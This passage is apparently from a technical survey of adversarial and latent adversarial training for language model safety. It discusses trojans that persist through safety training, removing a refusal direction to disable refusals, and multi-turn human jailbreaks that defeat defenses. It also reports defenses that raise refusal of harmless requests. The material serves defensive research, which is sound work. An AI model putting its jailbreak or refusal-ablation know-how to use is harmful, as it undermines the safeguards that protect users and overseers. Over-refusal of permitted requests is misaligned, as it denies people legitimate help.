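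The optimal weights have a simple form. An example with loss $L_i$ gets a weight proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{L_i}{\lambda+\kappa}\right),$$

where $\kappa$ is a small constant that stabilises training and $\lambda$ controls the strength of the reweighting. With losses of 1 and 3 and $\lambda+\kappa=1$, the harder example gets 88% of the weight. With $\lambda+\kappa=10$, it gets 55%.

WARDEN helped most where the original method had left a model vulnerable. On Mistral-7B, it reduced CAPO's average attack success rate from 44.1% to 20.6% with little change in utility, and CAT's from 10.0% to about 5.7%. The 20.6% came from recalculating $\lambda$ at every step. Holding $\lambda$ fixed at 5 gave 53.6%, which is worse than CAPO without reweighting.

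Some of the gains came with more refusals of harmless requests. On Zephyr, the version with recalculated $\lambda$ reduced CAPO's average attack success rate from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the model answered only 47.5% of the 40 harmless requests, down from 97.5%. On Llama3-8B, a version that learned $\lambda$ during training reduced CAT's average from 6.3% to zero, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 100% to 65%. Adding WARDEN to MixAT on the same model, however, lowered the average attack success rate from 3.1% to 1.3% and raised the share of harmless requests answered from 90% to 100%.

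Zhang and colleagues tested plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. They did not test PAIR or inpainting, the attacks to which CAT is most vulnerable. Reweighting can only emphasise failures that the training prompts and their perturbations already expose, so there is little reason to expect it to help much against wordings missing from training.

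## Does training on hidden-layer perturbations fix failures that nobody has found?

Training on hidden-layer perturbations can weaken planted failures without using the inputs that trigger them, but the effect is unreliable, and the training has sometimes strengthened them. There is better evidence that it protects language models against jailbreaks that were not used in training. But the researchers in those experiments already knew which behaviour they wanted to prevent.

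### What testing on inputs can miss

Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, considers how much we can conclude from a model's good behaviour in training. He is concerned with "unacceptable" behaviour, a category that leaves out honest mistakes. Suppose a model has the same unknown chance of behaving unacceptably at every step, and has behaved acceptably at all $n$ steps of training. If we start with no reason to favour any value of that chance over another, the probability of at least one failure in the next $m$ steps is

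$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}.$$

When deployment lasts as long as training, this is about one half. It falls to 1% only if training lasts about 99 times as long as deployment.

The formula also assumes that deployment inputs come from the same distribution as training inputs. This assumption is false if a model fails only on a trigger that appears in deployment but never in training. Hubinger's example is a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a large number that nobody is known to have factored. The model can check the factors by multiplying them, but an adversary who wants to expose the failure has to find them first, and someone may well publish them only after deployment.

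Adversarial training searches for failures before they occur. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) proposed it for settings in which a single bad action could be catastrophic. But according to Casper and colleagues, the resulting classifiers remained somewhat vulnerable even to the method used to generate their training attacks. Casper and colleagues also cite *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and others, 2024), a paper on trojans that persist through safety training. In one of its experiments, adversarial training entrenched the trojan.

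### Describing an input without producing it

Hubinger builds on a proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to give the adversary an easier task. The adversary describes a situation, such as "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048", instead of supplying a complete input. This description is called a pseudo-input. An overseer then judges whether the model would behave unacceptably in that situation. Training on pseudo-inputs is called relaxed adversarial training.

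Christiano set two conditions for pseudo-inputs. If the model behaves unacceptably on any pseudo-input, the adversary must be able to find such a case easily. It must also remain fairly easy for the model to behave acceptably on all pseudo-inputs. The second condition rules out descriptions such as "an input that would make the model want to kill everyone", because no model could pass that test. Relaxing the adversary's task therefore risks penalizing a model during training for failures that cannot occur.

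Hubinger deals with this risk by weighting each pseudo-input by its probability. Let $C$ be the event that the model behaves unacceptably on an input from deployment, and treat a pseudo-input $\alpha$ as a condition that each input either meets or doesn't. He approximates the risk as

$$P(C)\;\approx\;\max_{\alpha}\;P(\alpha)\,P(C\mid\alpha).$$

The first factor is the chance that the situation arises, and the second is the chance that the model fails if it does. So an impossible situation adds nothing to the estimate, however badly the model would behave in it.

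Hubinger wrote that the approximation is exact if and only if some pseudo-input $\alpha$ holds in precisely the cases where the model fails. A commenter pointed out that this condition is too strict. The product equals $P(\alpha\text{ and }C)$, which cannot exceed $P(C)$ and equals it whenever $\alpha$ holds in every case where the model fails, even if $\alpha$ also holds in many cases where the model behaves well. For example, a pseudo-input that is true of every input makes the approximation exact.

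The correction shows that the formula's result depends heavily on which inputs a pseudo-input can cover. Suppose a model has 1,000 separate triggers, each occurring in one input in a million and always causing a failure. The true risk is about one in a thousand. If each pseudo-input can describe only one trigger, the formula gives one in a million. A pseudo-input that covers all inputs gives the right answer, but only if someone can already estimate how often the model fails across all inputs, which was the original problem. Hubinger accepts that his formulation moves much of the work from the adversary to whoever estimates the probabilities, and concludes that the overseer would need to understand the model's internal workings to estimate them.

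### Editing the activations

*Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) replaces the description with a direct change to the activations. Jermyn calls the model being trained the Agent and the adversary the Surgeon. The Surgeon edits the Agent's activations to raise its loss, for example by following the gradient, and training then adjusts the Agent to behave well despite the edits. The Surgeon doesn't need the factors in the RSA-2048 example, because the Agent must contain a switch between good and bad behaviour, and the Surgeon only needs to flip it.

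An unrestricted Surgeon can always make the model fail. If a language model is being trained never to output a certain word, the Surgeon can push the final activations towards that word. Jermyn therefore suggests barring the Surgeon from the last few layers, limiting the size of each change, and letting it alter perhaps no more than 10% of a layer's activations.

Limiting how much each activation can change may also prevent the Surgeon from flipping the switch. Suppose an activation $s$ is normally 0 and jumps to 100 when the factors appear, and the model misbehaves when $s$ exceeds 50. A Surgeon that can change each activation by at most 5 cannot flip this switch directly. It might succeed by changing the many activations that feed into $s$, but one commenter warned that this could be as hard as finding the factors. The commenter suggested limiting the total change instead, so that the Surgeon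 could make one large change or many small ones.

A large enough budget does not guarantee that the attack will find the switch. If the harmful behaviour depends on $\max(s-50,\,0)$, the derivative of this expression with respect to $s$ is zero at $s=0$. PGD therefore has no gradient that would lead it to increase $s$, even though a large enough increase would expose the failure.

Commenters also worried that the training could teach a model to hide its switch from the Surgeon instead of removing it. Jermyn agreed this could happen, but hoped models would become truly robust instead. He thinks the method must start early in training, because a model that already deceives its developers may have encrypted its internal computations.

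Moving from descriptions to activations also removes Hubinger's safeguard against impossible failures, because latent adversarial training has no counterpart to $P(\alpha)$. It gives an edit full weight even if no input could produce a similar activation. Certified image classifiers lose accuracy partly because they must withstand activations that no allowed image produces, and latent adversarial training could reduce accuracy for the same reason. Casper and colleagues think unreachable activations might be useful because they might expose failures that developers haven't found through inputs. Whether training on them helps or harms the model depends on whether protecting it at those activations also protects it on the inputs that cause the undiscovered failures.

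### Trojans without their triggers

Casper and colleagues tested this by planting failures in each model. They fine-tuned the model on data that contained eight trojans, then on clean data with one of three kinds of perturbation: worst-case in a hidden layer (LAT), worst-case in the input or embeddings, or random in the hidden layer. The second round of fine-tuning never used the triggers. They then measured how much of each trojan remained and, in the classification tasks, how well the model withstood attacks it hadn't been trained on.

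ResNet-50 had eight trojans, each of which made it give a particular wrong label. Four of the triggers were small patches pasted onto the image, and four were natural features that some images already contained. The text classifier had to recognise descriptions of people being injured, and its trojans were eight mislabelled sentences, each repeated 250 times in the training data. One of these, labelled "non-injurious", described an AI accident that had seriously hurt people. Llama-2-7B-chat had to memorise nonsensical sentences, each following a trigger keyword such as "alpha" or "bravo".

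Casper and colleagues ran each method with several radii and evaluated it at several points in training. For each test, they drew a Pareto frontier, the set of results that no other result beats on both clean performance and robustness. The percentages in the table show how much more LAT increased the area under this frontier than training on input or embedding perturbations did.

| Model and data | Layer perturbed in LAT | Attacks or harmful text | Trojans |
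|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | After the last residual block | LAT's gain 68% larger | LAT's gain 68% larger for patches, 1.5% for natural features |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, injury descriptions | 3 of 24 | LAT's gain 1.1% larger | LAT's gain 1.0% larger |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, Anthropic-HH | 4 of 32 | No clear difference | LAT better |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, BeaverTails | 4 of 32 | LAT better at forgetting harmful text | Embedding perturbations better |

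LAT's advantage was clearest on images. Its networks made up the whole frontier in all three tests, including one with 18 kinds of image attack that none of the networks had been trained on. Training on pixel perturbations usually made the network less robust to those attacks. But LAT had almost no advantage on the natural-feature trojans, which resemble failures that might occur without an attacker.

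On text, the input-space method perturbed embeddings, so the comparison is between two kinds of activation perturbation. It doesn't show how LAT compares with training on actual adversarial text. LAT's lead on injury descriptions was about 1% and came mainly from models that balanced clean performance and robustness. The other methods did better on other parts of the frontier between the two.

The Llama results are harder to reconcile with the argument for LAT. The two experiments used the same eight trojans, model and layer, but different conversation data. LAT removed the trojans better with one dataset and worse with the other. For some settings and stopping points, all three methods, including training on random perturbations, strengthened a trojan. Casper and colleagues could detect this because they knew the triggers, but a developer without them could not measure whether training had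 removed or strengthened a trojan.

These experiments are the most direct test of the argument, because LAT used neither the triggers nor the trojan responses. They show that LAT can, in some settings, remove failures that its training examples don't include. However, the trojans had recently been added in a short round of fine-tuning, and failures that develop over a whole training run may be harder to remove.

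### A layer near the output, and a choice of settings

The image experiment may also have a simpler explanation than Jermyn's switch. In ResNet-50, only average pooling and one linear layer follow the layer that Casper and colleagues perturbed. Let $w_j$ be the linear layer's weights for class $j$, and $y$ the correct class. If a perturbation changes the pooled activations by a vector of length $\rho$, the logit of class $j$ can gain at most

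$$\rho\,\lVert w_j-w_y\rVert_2$$

on the logit of class $y$. Training against this attack mostly means making the correct class win by a wider margin. Some of these perturbations may increase an activation that signals a patch, and training could then weaken its connection to the trojan's label, as Jermyn intended. But wider margins could also explain the result, particularly since LAT improved robustness to the 18 other attacks by a similar amount. Jermyn himself advised against edits this close to the output because they make the Surgeon's task too easy.

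Casper and colleagues chose which layers to perturb by trying several and comparing both clean and robust performance. For injury descriptions, they compared layers using the same kind of test as in the main experiment, with human-written attacks. Most early layers did relatively well, and layer 3 did best over three training runs. So they did not train on the human-written attacks, but they did use them to help choose the layer.

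The Pareto frontier also involves selection, because it includes only the radii and stopping points that did best on the final tests. This applies to all three methods, so it doesn't obviously favour LAT. But only the methods that perturb hidden layers require choosing a layer, and the choice matters. Casper and colleagues report that LAT is less predictable than training on input perturbations, takes more effort to configure, and has no principled way to choose the radius. A developer would have to choose the layer, radius and stopping point without seeing how they affect a failure that nobody has found. A stricter test would fix these settings on one set of trojans, then try them on trojans planted by someone else.

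### When the harmful behaviour is known

Casper and colleagues used an adversary that only tries to make the correct answer less likely. They suggested that future work use targeted attacks, in which the adversary tries to produce a particular harmful output. Sheshadri and others developed this into targeted LAT in 2024. It works much like continuous adversarial training, but the adversary perturbs a hidden layer instead of the embeddings.

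Developers who use targeted LAT must know what the failure looks like, but they don't need to know which prompt causes it. Sheshadri and others reported that the method improved resistance to jailbreaks, made unlearned knowledge harder to restore, and helped remove backdoors without requiring knowledge of the trigger. The last result supports part of Jermyn's argument, but it is weaker evidence about failures whose harmful output nobody has thought of.

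Two related methods perturb a direction associated with refusal and don't use a harmful reply. ReFAT steers the model's hidden state for a harmful request towards its average state on harmless prompts. Deep-Refusal removes the refusal direction at randomly chosen layers and token positions. Both methods train the model to refuse despite the change. This training targets failures to refuse, so it does not cover a trojan that inserts a subtle error into an ordinary answer.

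Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, re-ran all three methods and DAT, the method that perturbs embeddings of prompts from a diffusion model, against seven kinds of jailbreak. They scored replies with StrongREJECT, an automatic evaluator that gives higher scores to more harmful replies. Averaged over the seven attacks, the four methods scored between 8.7 and 10.2 on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 29.4 for the original model, and between 10.9 and 12.7 on Mistral-7B, compared with 50.8. Using a harmful target or a refusal direction therefore made little difference to the average.

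The averages hide a weakness to CodeChameleon, an attack that disguises the request through encryption and code. It scored 23.3 on the original Qwen and between 18.9 and 20.2 after each kind of training. The methods barely protected against this attack, though they protected well against several others that weren't used in training. Even where LAT works against text attacks, it doesn't always make a model robust to changes in its activations, as the steering results for a LAT-trained Llama showed.

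### Many perturbations without a target

Chen and colleagues think the earlier methods fail against unfamiliar jailbreaks because their perturbations all cause similar harmful behaviour. In their own method, the adversary looks for a set of perturbations that each strongly change the model's later activations in a different way, without being given a harmful reply or a refusal direction.

The adversary starts with 64 random directions $v_1,\dots,v_{64}$ of length 1. It adds one of them, multiplied by a fixed strength, to the activations at layer 10 for every token of a harmful prompt. It then measures how much the activations at layer 20 change. Let $c_k$ be the average change that direction $v_k$ causes over eight harmful prompts. The adversary puts these averages into the columns of a matrix $C$ and adjusts the directions to increase its nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values:

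$$\max_{v_1,\dots,v_{64}}\;\lVert C\rVert_*,\qquad C=[c_1,\dots,c_{64}].$$

The nuclear norm is larger when the directions cause larger changes and when those changes differ from each other. If two directions cause the same change of length 1, the singular values are $\sqrt2$ and 0, so the norm is about 1.41. If the two changes are perpendicular, both singular values are 1 and the norm is 2. Doubling the length of both changes doubles the norm in either case. Because each $c_k$ is an average, a direction that pushes different prompts in opposite ways adds little to the norm.

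This objective does not refer to harm, but the directions it finds often produce harmful replies. In one trace, the initial random directions did so in 17% of cases, and two rounds of optimisation raised this to 72%. Different directions led to different kinds of reply, including role-play, code, other languages and direct compliance. The random directions were more varied than the optimised ones by a standard measure of the spread of singular values, but they were not a useful adversary because most of the replies they produced were still refusals.

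Training then makes the model refuse harmful requests under all 64 directions. For harmless requests, it keeps the perturbed model's predictions close to those of the original, unperturbed model. The table shows StrongREJECT scores, except in the last column, which shows how often the model refused harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. TAP is an attack in which another language model searches through many rewritings of a request.

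| Model and training | GCG | TAP | CodeChameleon | Average of seven attacks | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 49.9 | 34.3 | 23.3 | 29.4 | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, targeted LAT | 6.9 | 17.7 | 19.9 | 10.2 | 21.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DAT | 4.0 | 12.7 | 19.4 | 8.7 | 15.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, target-free LAT | 1.3 | 11.6 | 6.3 | 4.1 | 12.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 29.8 | 21.2 | 22.3 | 15.7 | 10.0% |
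| Llama-3-8B, targeted LAT | 4.5 | 7.8 | 19.2 | 6.6 | 38.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, DAT | 3.3 | 7.7 | 19.0 | 6.3 | 27.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, target-free LAT | 2.2 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 4.2 | 19.5% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 63.3 | 65.5 | 25.9 | 50.8 | 1.2% |
| Mistral-7B, targeted LAT | 9.7 | 19.3 | 22.8 | 12.7 | 4.7% |
| Mistral-7B, DAT | 7.9 | 14.1 | 21.4 | 10.9 | 3.3% |
| Mistral-7B, target-free LAT | 3.2 | 11.2 | 8.9 | 5.3 | 4.2% |

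The CodeChameleon scores are the best evidence here that training on hidden perturbations can prepare a model for an unfamiliar attack. Target-free LAT used only plain requests in training, yet it reduced this attack's scores to between 6.3 and 8.9, while the other methods left them near 20. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to directions that make the model reply in code. Repeating the training without those directions would test this explanation. Target-free LAT's advantage over DAT is much smaller against TAP on Qwen and Llama. On Llama, it also did slightly worse than targeted LAT against an attack that learns from earlier successful prompts.

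Some of the reduction in refusals may come from the training data. Target-free LAT used 1,000 harmless training requests from OR-Bench, which also supplied the test for excessive refusal. The training and test requests did not overlap but are probably similar. Even so, the model refused harmless requests more often after training than before in all three cases.

To test whether variety explains the gains, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen with no perturbation, with one targeted perturbation, with all of 512 learned directions, and with the 64 most dissimilar of them. The 64 directions protected the model as well as all 512 did, and both sets protected it better than the single perturbation. Chen and colleagues call this causal evidence that variety matters more than the number of directions. The result shows that most of the 512 directions were redundant, but 64 untargeted directions differ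 from a single targeted perturbation in number as well as variety. Isolating the effect of variety would require a comparison with 64 similar directions, which is missing. In a separate test, increasing the number of directions from 16 to 64 improved robustness considerably.

The radius problem also remains. Chen and colleagues used a perturbation strength of 15 for Qwen but 1.5 for Llama and Mistral. In their comparison of settings on Qwen, a strength of 15 and a batch of eight prompts gave the lowest jailbreak scores. Their choice may therefore have benefited from knowledge of the test attacks, as Casper and colleagues' choice of layer did.

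Chen and colleagues tested jailbreaks but not trojans. Their results support a limited version of the argument, that training on internal changes can protect against new ways of causing a familiar failure. The adversary still starts from harmful requests, and the model is still trained to refuse them. If one of the directions activated a trojan on a harmless request, the method might weaken the trojan, because training would pull the model back towards its normal answer. But the adversary never searches harmless requests for such a direction, so it would find one only by chance.

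## Do prompts and activation perturbations exploit the same weakness?

Many single-message jailbreaks exploit the same weakness as a very simple activation perturbation. In the chat models researchers have examined, refusal depends heavily on one direction in the residual stream, and both kinds of attack reduce the model's activation along it. Jailbreaks that disguise a request or spread it over a conversation seem to work at least partly in other ways, and models trained on activation perturbations often fail against them.

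### A direction that controls refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They computed candidate steering vectors in the usual way, by subtracting a model's average activation on 128 harmless instructions from its average on 128 harmful ones. They did this at every layer and for every template token after the instruction, then kept the candidate that best switched refusal on and off for a separate set of instructions while changing little else.

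Let $\hat r$ be the chosen vector, scaled to length 1. Removing this direction from an activation $h$ gives

$$h' = h-\hat r\,(\hat r\cdot h).$$

For example, if $h=(3,4)$ and $\hat r=(1,0)$, removing the component of $h$ along $\hat r$ leaves $(0,4)$. When Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and token position, the models refused far fewer of 100 harmful requests. Adding the vector at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma-7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

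Arditi and colleagues tested whether prompts also affect the refusal direction, using one adversarial suffix that makes Qwen-1.8B comply with harmful requests. They gave the model 128 harmful requests alone, with this suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length. The last token's activation had a high cosine similarity with the refusal direction when the request stood alone or had a random suffix. With the adversarial suffix, the similarity fell to about the level of harmless requests. The eight attention heads that contribute most to the refusal direction also attended less to the request and more to the suffix. They acknowledge that this analysis covers only one model and one suffix.

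*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) extended it to Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, and to four kinds of attack: GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and jailbreak templates written by people. For each kind, the average shift in activations when the attack succeeded pointed away from the refusal direction much more than chance would explain, except in the earliest layers.

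They then reran the successful jailbreaks while holding the activation along the refusal direction at its average for the original harmful requests. This blocked nearly all the attacks, so these jailbreaks work only when that activation is low. The test does not show that lowering the activation is all the jailbreaks do. Adding the refusal direction makes a model refuse even a question about yoga, so restoring the activation would probably also block a jailbreak that had other, equally important effects.

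### Training a model to refuse without the direction

Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), a defence by Yu and colleagues, trains a model to refuse harmful requests even when the refusal direction is removed from its activations. During training, ReFAT removes the direction at every layer for a random share of the harmful requests. The direction changes as the weights change, so ReFAT recomputes it every four training steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. ReFAT also trains the model on ordinary requests with helpful answers, without altering the activations. After training, the model runs without the removal step.

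In the terms used above, the perturbation set contains a single activation perturbation, $\eta=-\hat r(\hat r\cdot h)$, so there is nothing to search for. ReFAT needs about 1.5 forward passes and 1 backward pass per training step. CAT and LAT each need 11 of both, and R2D2 needs 2,566 and 6. In total passes, ReFAT is therefore about 9 times cheaper than CAT and LAT and about 1,000 times cheaper than R2D2. (Yu and colleagues give a factor of 1,700 for R2D2, which is the ratio of forward passes alone.)

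The table shows attack success rates on 400 harmful requests, averaged over three automatic judges. "Refusal training" uses the same data as ReFAT but does not remove the refusal direction during training. The last attack replaces the activations' component along the refusal direction at test time with its average value for harmless prompts.

| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Human-written templates | Refusal direction removed |
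|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 27.1% | 29.9% | 7.1% | 53.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, refusal training | 28.3% | 29.1% | 7.2% | 50.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 11.8% | 16.1% | 8.0% | 36.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, LAT | 9.1% | 20.7% | 6.3% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 5.5% | 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 63.5% | 69.7% | 72.9% | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B, refusal training | 57.5% | 43.4% | 15.3% | 70.0% |
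| Mistral-7B, CAT | 19.9% | 45.7% | 10.1% | 67.2% |
| Mistral-7B, ReFAT | 16.6% | 21.8% | 6.5% | 21.1% |
| Gemma-7B, original | 61.4% | 38.4% | 26.2% | 92.8% |
| Gemma-7B, refusal training | 54.7% | 29.5% | 9.9% | 44.2% |
| Gemma-7B, CAT | 14.9% | 14.8% | 9.4% | 64.4% |
| Gemma-7B, ReFAT | 11.6% | 8.8% | 9.9% | 18.8% |

The comparison with refusal training is the most informative, because the two methods differ only in the perturbation. Removing the direction during training cut GCG's success rate by 15 to 43 percentage points and PAIR's by 18 to 22. It made little difference against human-written templates on Llama and none on Gemma. Models trained with ReFAT refused no more of XSTest's harmless requests than those given only refusal training, but the training data included 150 examples from XSTest, so this is an easy test of excessive refusal.

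CAT shows that a model can resist adversarial prompts and still depend on the refusal direction. On Gemma, CAT reduced GCG's success rate from 61.4% to 14.9%, yet removing the direction still succeeded on 64.4% of requests. The two attacks could still share a mechanism, because CAT may make it harder for a prompt to suppress the direction without making the model less reliant on it. An activation attack would then bypass the part of the network that CAT strengthened. This may also explain why the LAT-trained Llama resisted an attack on its reply but not steering.

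Yu and colleagues also claim that removing the refusal direction approximates the worst activation perturbation, but their evidence is weak. They compared the refusal vector with 99 random vectors of the same length and ranked all 100 by how much each favoured a compliant reply. Refusal vectors from the last few layers ranked near the top. But random vectors are a weak comparison, just as random noise is for images. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3-8B's residual stream, the best of 99 random vectors typically has a cosine of only about 0.04 with the worst direction, so to first order any vector with a higher cosine would usually outrank all 99. Comparing the refusal vector with a perturbation found by PGD in the residual stream would be a better test.

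### Features that share directions

Superposition is one possible reason why a string of nonsense or a faint pattern of pixels can move an activation along a meaningful direction. In superposition, a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions, which requires some of the features' directions to overlap.

Two features are enough to see the effect. Suppose a layer represents them by vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ of length 1, with $v_1\cdot v_2=0.5$. An input that contains the features in amounts $a_1$ and $a_2$ produces the activation $h=a_1v_1+a_2v_2$. If the next layer measures the first feature by projecting onto $v_1$, it gets

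$$v_1\cdot h=a_1+0.5\,a_2.$$

Suppose an input belongs to class A if $a_1$ exceeds 1, and the network chooses class A if its measurement of $a_1$ exceeds 1. An input with $a_1=0.8$ and $a_2=0$ is not in class A, and the network classifies it correctly. An adversary can then change each amount by at most 0.15. If the two directions were perpendicular, the measurement could rise only to 0.95. Because they overlap, it can rise to $0.8+0.15+0.075=1.025$, and the network wrongly chooses class A.

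The effect grows with the number of features. If 100 other features each overlap with $v_1$ by 0.1, changing each of them by 0.15 in the right direction shifts the measurement by 1.5, ten times as much as changing the first feature by 0.15. Ordinary inputs contain only a few features at a time, so the overlaps rarely cause errors.

Elhage and others raised the possibility that superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), but they were hesitant to say how much it explains in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the idea in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, using small networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. These networks store more features when each feature appears more rarely. The networks that stored more features were also more vulnerable, except for a dip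 where pairs of features pointed in opposite directions. Adversarial training made the networks store fewer features, and in one comparison it roughly halved the average overlap between features.

Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in a real image classifier, ResNet-18, so they looked for indirect signs of it. They trained sparse autoencoders, which describe each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately for adversarially trained networks, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. But activations that vary mainly along a few directions would also be easier to reconstruct. In the network's last stage, images altered by a PGD attack activated 351 dictionary features on average, compared with 126 for unaltered images. This fits the idea that an attack changes many features slightly.

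Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out which input change is best for the attacker. Their small network has a linear encoder with weight matrix $W$, followed by a linear layer that scores class $c$ as $w_c\cdot h$. The input perturbation that most increases the score of class $k$ relative to class $j$ is proportional to

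$$W^\top(w_k-w_j).$$

This is the vector $J^\top v$ from the earlier comparison of the two worst cases, where $v$ is the direction of the worst activation perturbation, here $w_k-w_j$. PGD found nearly the same perturbations, with average cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned perpendicular class directions. In that case all 1,000 attacks failed, and any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer.

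Superposition may also explain why an adversarial example for one network often fools another. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting points and tried each one's adversarial examples on the others. When features occurred independently in the data, the networks arranged them differently and only 5% of attacks carried over. When a strong pattern governed which features occurred together, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% carried over.

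They then added a narrow layer just before the output of a vision transformer that classifies CIFAR-10 images. For each successful pixel attack from class $s$ to class $t$, they compared the attack's effect on the scores of the eight other classes with the effect of moving the activation along $w_t-w_s$. The correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. In the two-dimensional layer, the pixel attack therefore moved the activation much as a worst-case activation perturbation would.

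Part of that correlation probably comes from the low dimension. Any attack that raises the score of class $t$ relative to class $s$ must shift the activation in a direction within 90 degrees of $w_t-w_s$. In two dimensions, shifts spread evenly over that range would have an average cosine of 0.64 with $w_t-w_s$. The two-dimensional layer also reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 89.3% to 58.7%. In a more realistic experiment without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples but not necessary.

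Both experimental studies used toy networks and image classifiers. If superposition also explains adversarial suffixes, a suffix should activate many unrelated features that each overlap slightly with the refusal direction. Researchers could check this by running a sparse autoencoder on a chat model's activations with and without the suffix.

### More than one direction

Later work suggests that refusal involves several directions, so removing one would imitate only some attacks. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. The directions were clearly distinct, although those for safety refusals were more like each other than like those for refusing tasks that were too vague or beyond the model's abilities. Steering along any of them gave much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and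 refusing harmless ones. But removing directions instead left several components of refusal in place.

According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, Wollschläger and others (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and others (2025) found one direction that represents harmfulness and another that represents refusal, at different token positions. A jailbreak can suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. This may explain an apparent conflict that Arditi and others mention. Their adversarial suffix strongly suppressed the refusal direction, whereas Zou and others had earlier found that suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness.

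In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found that training on activation perturbations concentrated refusal in fewer directions, and that removing one did more damage. They compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the original, one trained on embedding perturbations, and one trained on perturbations to fourth-layer activations (latent adversarial training, or LAT). They computed the difference in activations between the harmful and harmless instructions in each of 100 pairs, then measured how much of the variation in these differences lay along each principal direction. They also removed each model's own refusal direction and tested the model on 520 harmful requests.

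| Training | Variance in first component | Variance in second component | Harmful requests refused after removal (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4% | 4.8% | 20.4% (16.9–23.9%) |
| Embedding perturbations | 43.8% | 4.8% | 38.1% (33.9–42.3%) |
| LAT | about 54% | about 20% | 16.9% (13.7–20.1%) |

After LAT, two components contained about 75% of the variance, compared with 54% in the original model. Most of the increase was in the second component. Abbas and colleagues think this concentration makes refusal easier to capture in a single vector, and so easier to remove. The refusal vector computed from the LAT model was the most effective against all three models.

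The LAT model resisted vectors from the other two models slightly better than those models did, but was more vulnerable to its own vector. This greater vulnerability is clear only in comparison with embedding training. The intervals for LAT and the original model overlap, so LAT may not have made the model more vulnerable than before. An attacker who can alter activations can also compute the model's own vector, so the relevant test uses that vector. A test with a vector from another model would make LAT look safer than it is.

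Yu and colleagues found a similar result for Llama-3-8B, where removing the refusal direction succeeded more often after LAT (45.0%) than after CAT (36.5%). In both studies, the model trained on embedding perturbations withstood a change to its hidden layers better than the model trained on hidden-layer perturbations. LAT trains against small worst-case changes at chosen layers, so it does not necessarily protect against removal of the refusal direction, which acts on every layer and can be large.

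### Human attackers and longer conversations

Most of the attacks so far are automated and use a single message. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) asked experienced testers to attack four defended versions of Llama-3-8B through an ordinary chat interface. Up to three people tried each of 240 harmful requests. Each attempt could last up to 30 minutes and use any number of messages. The testers could not see or change the models' internals.

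Three of the defences work on internal representations. LAT is the targeted version by Sheshadri and others. Representation rerouting (RR) disrupts the internal states that lead to harmful replies, and CYGNET is a closed model that uses a similar idea. The fourth defence, DERTA, trains the model's output, teaching the model to refuse even partway through a reply. The table compares the testers with automated attacks. "Any of six" counts a request if at least one of six attacks succeeded on it.

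| Defence | GCG | PAIR | Any of six automated attacks | Human conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 2.9% | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 2.9% | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 29.6% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 70.4% |

CYGNET's developers produced its automated results and may have used different settings, so those results are not directly comparable with the human result. For the other three defences, the human success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of all six automated attacks combined. More than 90% of the successful human attacks took more than one message.

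These figures don't isolate the effect of a longer conversation, because the testers could also adapt their approach, try repeatedly and adjust the randomness of the model's replies. Li and colleagues did not test an undefended model in the same way, so we can't tell how much each defence hindered the testers. PAIR's success rate again varies between studies, at 5.8% against LAT here but 20.7% in Yu and colleagues' test. DERTA did worst of all, so the problem is not specific to defences that train internal representations.

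The CYGNET results also show that testing with an activation attack can underestimate the danger from text attacks. The developers' attack on CYGNET's input embeddings succeeded on 7.9% of requests, while people using only text succeeded on 70.4%. An attacker who can set the embeddings freely can in principle do at least as much as one who types, but the search for embeddings may miss what a person finds, and an attack confined to one message cannot reproduce a conversation.

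### Which attacks the perturbation imitates

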